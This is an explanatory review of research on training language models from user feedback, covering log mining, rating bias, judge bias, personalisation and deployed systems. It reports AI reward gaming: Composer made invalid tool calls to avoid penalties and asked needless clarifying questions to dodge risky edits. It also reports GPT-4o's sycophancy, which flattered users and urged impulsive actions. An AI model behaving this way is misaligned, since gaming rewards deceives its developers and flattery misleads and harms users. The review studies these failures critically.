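Paid annotators usually judge answers to questions that other people asked. Users know what they wanted and often react without being asked, at almost no cost to the developer. But users tend to ask about things they don't know, so they often lack the expertise to judge the answers they get.

The man on warfarin could react to an answer about ibuprofen in several ways:

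| Signal | Example | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Approval button | He clicks thumbs-up. | He may have liked the tone, or been relieved to hear he could take ibuprofen. |
| Explicit correction | "No, the leaflet says not to mix them." | He may have misread the leaflet. |
| Rephrasing | He asks the same question in other words. | The answer may have been poor, or he may want a different one. |
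| Leaving | He closes the chat. | He may have what he needs, or he may have given up. |

Users can respond to a model's answer by correcting it, pressing a rating button, rephrasing their question or leaving. Only a correction shows developers what to change. A rating records whether the user liked the answer but not why, and when users rephrase or leave, developers have to infer whether they liked it.

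### Extracting corrections from logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. They read 223 of these conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users rephrased their request 37 times and asked for clarification 24 times. They pointed out an error and supplied the correction 18 times, said only that something was wrong 13 times, and praised the answer 9 times.

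To automate the search, the researchers gave the open model Mixtral a whole conversation and a definition of each type of feedback. They prompted it to quote every passage that contained feedback and name its type, and a program discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. Mixtral extracted 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched the manual annotations. These matches covered 57% of the manually annotated feedback. Some of the mismatches were debatable. For example, after a model explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question.

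Run on the full collection, the method extracted 173,859 passages. If its precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 of them are real feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in about 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. But by the paper's counts, at least 61% of all the labelled messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have been about as precise.

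*Learning through Discernment* (2026) takes a stricter approach, in which a model first decides whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, and thanks for the effort do not count. The model scores the answer only if the verdict is clear, using 100 (exactly right), 80, 20 or 0 (wrong). This discards a lot of data, but it avoids counting "thanks for trying" as praise. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the user in two of the experiments, and real users' reactions may be harder to interpret.

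### Why the users who respond are not a random sample

The passages extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M contained about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive, probably because correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it gains them nothing. About two thirds of the conversations were too short to contain any follow-up, and the log doesn't show whether those users left satisfied.

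*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that people who click feedback buttons are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and that a plain average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from true quality. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users, and that 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developers receive 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%, although 80% of users were satisfied.

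This bias would not harm training if it were the same for every answer. If satisfied users were always a tenth as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, the log-odds of approval would fall by ln 10, about 2.3, for every answer, and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when the bias differs between kinds of answer. If an answer satisfied only 30% of its users, but satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, its approval rate would be 30%, slightly higher than that of the answer that satisfied 80%.

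Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users often came to test models, the prompts that led to praise had lower average quality than random prompts, and many were jailbreak attempts. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality. Training on all praised answers would therefore reward good answers in WildChat but unsafe ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

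*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes a correction that estimates, for each topic, how likely users are to respond and how likely a response is to be positive. The corrected estimates were off from true quality by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. But the feedback was simulated, and the method needed prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click.

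### Mixed results from using what users wrote

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training, beyond the fact that somebody complained. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had responded negatively and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the user's earlier message. In one version it was given the original answer and the complaint, and in the other it was given neither. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and come from real users.

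| Conversations and trained model | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint improved MT-Bench results in three of four cases but worsened WildBench results in all four. The complaints also didn't identify especially useful prompts. Training on new answers to randomly chosen prompts, written without feedback, gave equal or better results in six of eight comparisons. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model.

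One explanation in the paper is that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The training method would encourage such guessing. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give the vegan recipe in response to the first message alone.

### Self-distillation on 14,000 conversations

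In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used the user's next message as feedback, without writing new answers. They applied SDPO, the self-distillation method that compares each token's probability with and without the feedback. When a user asks for "YES or NO", gets a full sentence and complains, training makes the extra words less likely.

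The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. It supplied 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. The last row of the table shows results from a run on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
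| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most gains were small. Qwen3-4B had the largest, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but got worse at the mathematics and coding questions that make up Arena-Hard's hard prompts. Training on randomly chosen conversations, rather than ones with clear feedback, gave smaller gains and a slight loss on hard prompts.

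The models did not improve by copying the logged answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. It is less certain that the users' words caused the gains. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to use a future message as guidance, which could change the model's style regardless of the message's content. Unrelated messages produced almost no training signal in a set of examples, but a full training run with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations would be a stronger test.

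These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the baselines differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared a trained model with the same model before training. Liu and colleagues asked whether a complaint adds anything to a fresh answer from a stronger model, which is harder to improve on.

### Corrections that LLM judges fail to credit

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback looks unhelpful partly because LLM judges don't notice the corrections. A model revised each faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, read the feedback and checked whether each revision addressed it. In a separate test, the same judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

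The researchers first ran the test on faults they had planted. They had Gemini 3 Flash alter good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback in the style of a hurried user and served as the "large" model that revised the answers. The "small" model was Qwen3-8B. The researchers then repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

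| Data and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted faults, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not. For the large model on real conversations, the judge preferred the answer that left the problem unfixed in 62.8% of these cases and called a tie in 3.3%.

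Even vague feedback helped. In a smaller test with planted faults, a full correction raised the share of problems fixed by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. A reply such as "Nope" raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively. A thumbs-down might therefore give a model about a third of the benefit of a correction, at least when the model has a chance to revise.

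The judge could recognise the planted faults, since it chose the original answers over the altered copies at least 96.6% of the time. After revision, the two answers also differed in wording and layout, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style. The judge apparently gave these changes of style too much weight.

Judges also did worse where models most needed the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if the small model could fix the fault unaided and 72.2% if the small model needed feedback. The second group may simply contain harder questions, but developers would still have less accurate judgments for those cases.

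### How far to trust the results on real conversations

All the results in the table depend on the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem. The check agreed well with human annotators on planted faults (kappa 0.81), but much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24, based on 63 examples).

Suppose the check and the annotators each mark 70% of revisions as fixed. With a kappa of 0.24, they agree on about 68% of revisions, compared with 58% by chance. The annotators would confirm 77% of the check's "fixed" verdicts but only 47% of its "not fixed" verdicts. In pairs where the check marked only the revision with feedback as fixed, the annotators would confirm both verdicts about 36% of the time (0.77 × 0.47) if the errors are independent. A judge that preferred the revision with feedback in 34% of those pairs might therefore be making few mistakes.

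The annotators could also be wrong, since many topics were outside their expertise. No one checked the pairwise verdicts, because people found the long answers too hard to compare. The evidence of judge bias therefore comes mainly from the planted faults. When only one answer fixed the fault, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time for the large model. The check was accurate enough that its errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall.

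The rise from 70% to 89% on real conversations has another weakness. The check measures whether a revision addressed the user's feedback, and only one of the two revising prompts contained that feedback. If the patient wrote, "Drop the bleeding warning, ibuprofen is harmless", a revision that removed the warning could count as fixed. The check also covers new errors, but catching this one requires knowledge of the drug interaction.

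### What judge bias means for the earlier studies

Liu and colleagues relied on automatic scoring throughout. Before training any models, they used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's new answers. The reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases when given the original request alone, and in 48% when also given the complaint. This looks like the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, but some of those judgments may have been sensible, because a judge who reads only a request for pasta has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe.

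Judge bias could also explain part of the loss on WildBench, where the questions are harder and errors are more difficult to spot, but probably not all of it. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where using the complaints mostly helped, and Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8 is large. A judge that only overlooked corrections would score the two versions about equally, so for bias to explain the drop, the judge would also have to mark the answers down for something else. Grading the trained models on hard questions with known answers could settle this.

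The LLM judges used by AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard could have understated or overstated Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, since they may have missed real corrections or rewarded a more attractive style. Qwen3-4B's large gain on AlpacaEval and loss on mathematics and coding would fit a mostly stylistic change. Qwen3-8B's gains of 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro are small, but they are better evidence that the method works because a program scores IFEval and MMLU-Pro has an answer key.

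None of this shows how judge bias affects training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model.

### Feedback for everyone or for one user

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everybody who asks the same question. Only 47.9% was classified as applying to everybody. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and accepted 86.1%, rejected 7.3% and could not judge the rest.

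The other half is unsuitable for general training in its raw form. A model trained on the complaint about pasta might give vegan recipes to people who want cheese. Liu and colleagues did not report removing such feedback, which may have contributed to their poor results on WildBench. WildFeedback selects for dissatisfaction, so it may also contain many personal requests.

One reply can contain both a general and a personal lesson. Suppose the man hadn't mentioned his warfarin, and after reading the usual ibuprofen dose he writes, "I'm on warfarin, you should have told me to take something else." The model could learn to ask which other medicines people take, which would help every user, but it would be a mistake for it to steer everyone away from ibuprofen. A filter that sorts whole messages into relevant and irrelevant could discard the general lesson along with the personal one. It could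 also discard "make it shorter" each time it appears, even if most users want shorter answers.

Some feedback that is otherwise discarded is useful for personalisation. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model adapted again. Because Qwen3-8B filled both roles, the test rewards a model for learning what Qwen3-8B rates as casual.

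Updating a model after every reply doesn't show what it has learned about the user. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), the model keeps a written list of guesses about a user's preferences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises the list as new evidence arrives. Both the student and the teacher receive the list during self-distillation, and the teacher also receives the user's next message. On a task of predicting which flight a user would choose, Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.7% before training, 74.4% after ordinary self-distillation and 76.0% with the list. Most of the gain came from self-distillation, but a user could read the list and correct it.

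In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a few reusable styles, such as warm or impersonal and concise or thorough, instead of training on each user. A small classifier chooses among the styles based on the current request. Answers that already fit the style don't affect training. A language model wrote the critiques or played the students who gave the feedback, so this method, too, has not been tested on real users.

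Personalisation can also teach a model to give users responses it shouldn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whoever is talking to the model. If that person likes flattery, the model can be expected to learn to flatter them. They acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish benign users from those who gradually steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

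### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

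The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.7 for a flattering one, while the reward for user approval is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With a weight of 0.3 on approval, the honest answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.76. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy flatters 23% of the time. If the weight rises to 0.6, the honest answer scores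 0.76 and the flattering one 0.82, and the best policy flatters 65% of the time.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Testing whether users like a model is a poor check if the model was trained for approval, because flattery raises both the training reward and the test results.

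The company changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. In a controlled experiment, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether they receive the approval reward, and compare how often each endorses a user's false belief.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a controlled test, though it doesn't measure sycophancy. The developers trained a policy on signals from user behaviour and compared it with their existing policy for three weeks, with about 6,700 live users in each group. They tracked behaviours such as agreeing with the assistant, in both real and simulated conversations. One comparison found more agreement and appreciation and less disagreement under the new policy, but no clear change in how often users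 gained an insight. The new policy's answers could have been better or just more agreeable, and finding out which would require checking whether they were right.

### Deployed systems that learn from users

Developers of commercial products already train on user reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor updates Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the feedback is on answers from the model being trained or a very recent version of it.

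According to the company's own figures, the share of Composer's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28% in a trial with users, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because bad code often fails when they run it. But they may keep code with a security flaw they can't see, just as the evaluators approved faulty programs.

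Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

A subtler problem was that Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question scores 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than keep it, even if the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall in editing and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests. That is plausible when the trick annoys people, but the users who tried the sycophantic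 GPT-4o liked it.

Other developers use the signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes conversational models in production. Their developers trained classifiers to predict reactions such as emojis, requests for a new answer and thumbs-up clicks, but used only two predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would click thumbs-up. The developers used these to help select answers for the model to imitate. They did not use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which the paper calls an open research question. Selection limits how far the model can exploit a classifier's errors in one round, because the selected answers are ones the model already writes. It can still favour answers that keep people talking, whether or not the conversation benefits them.
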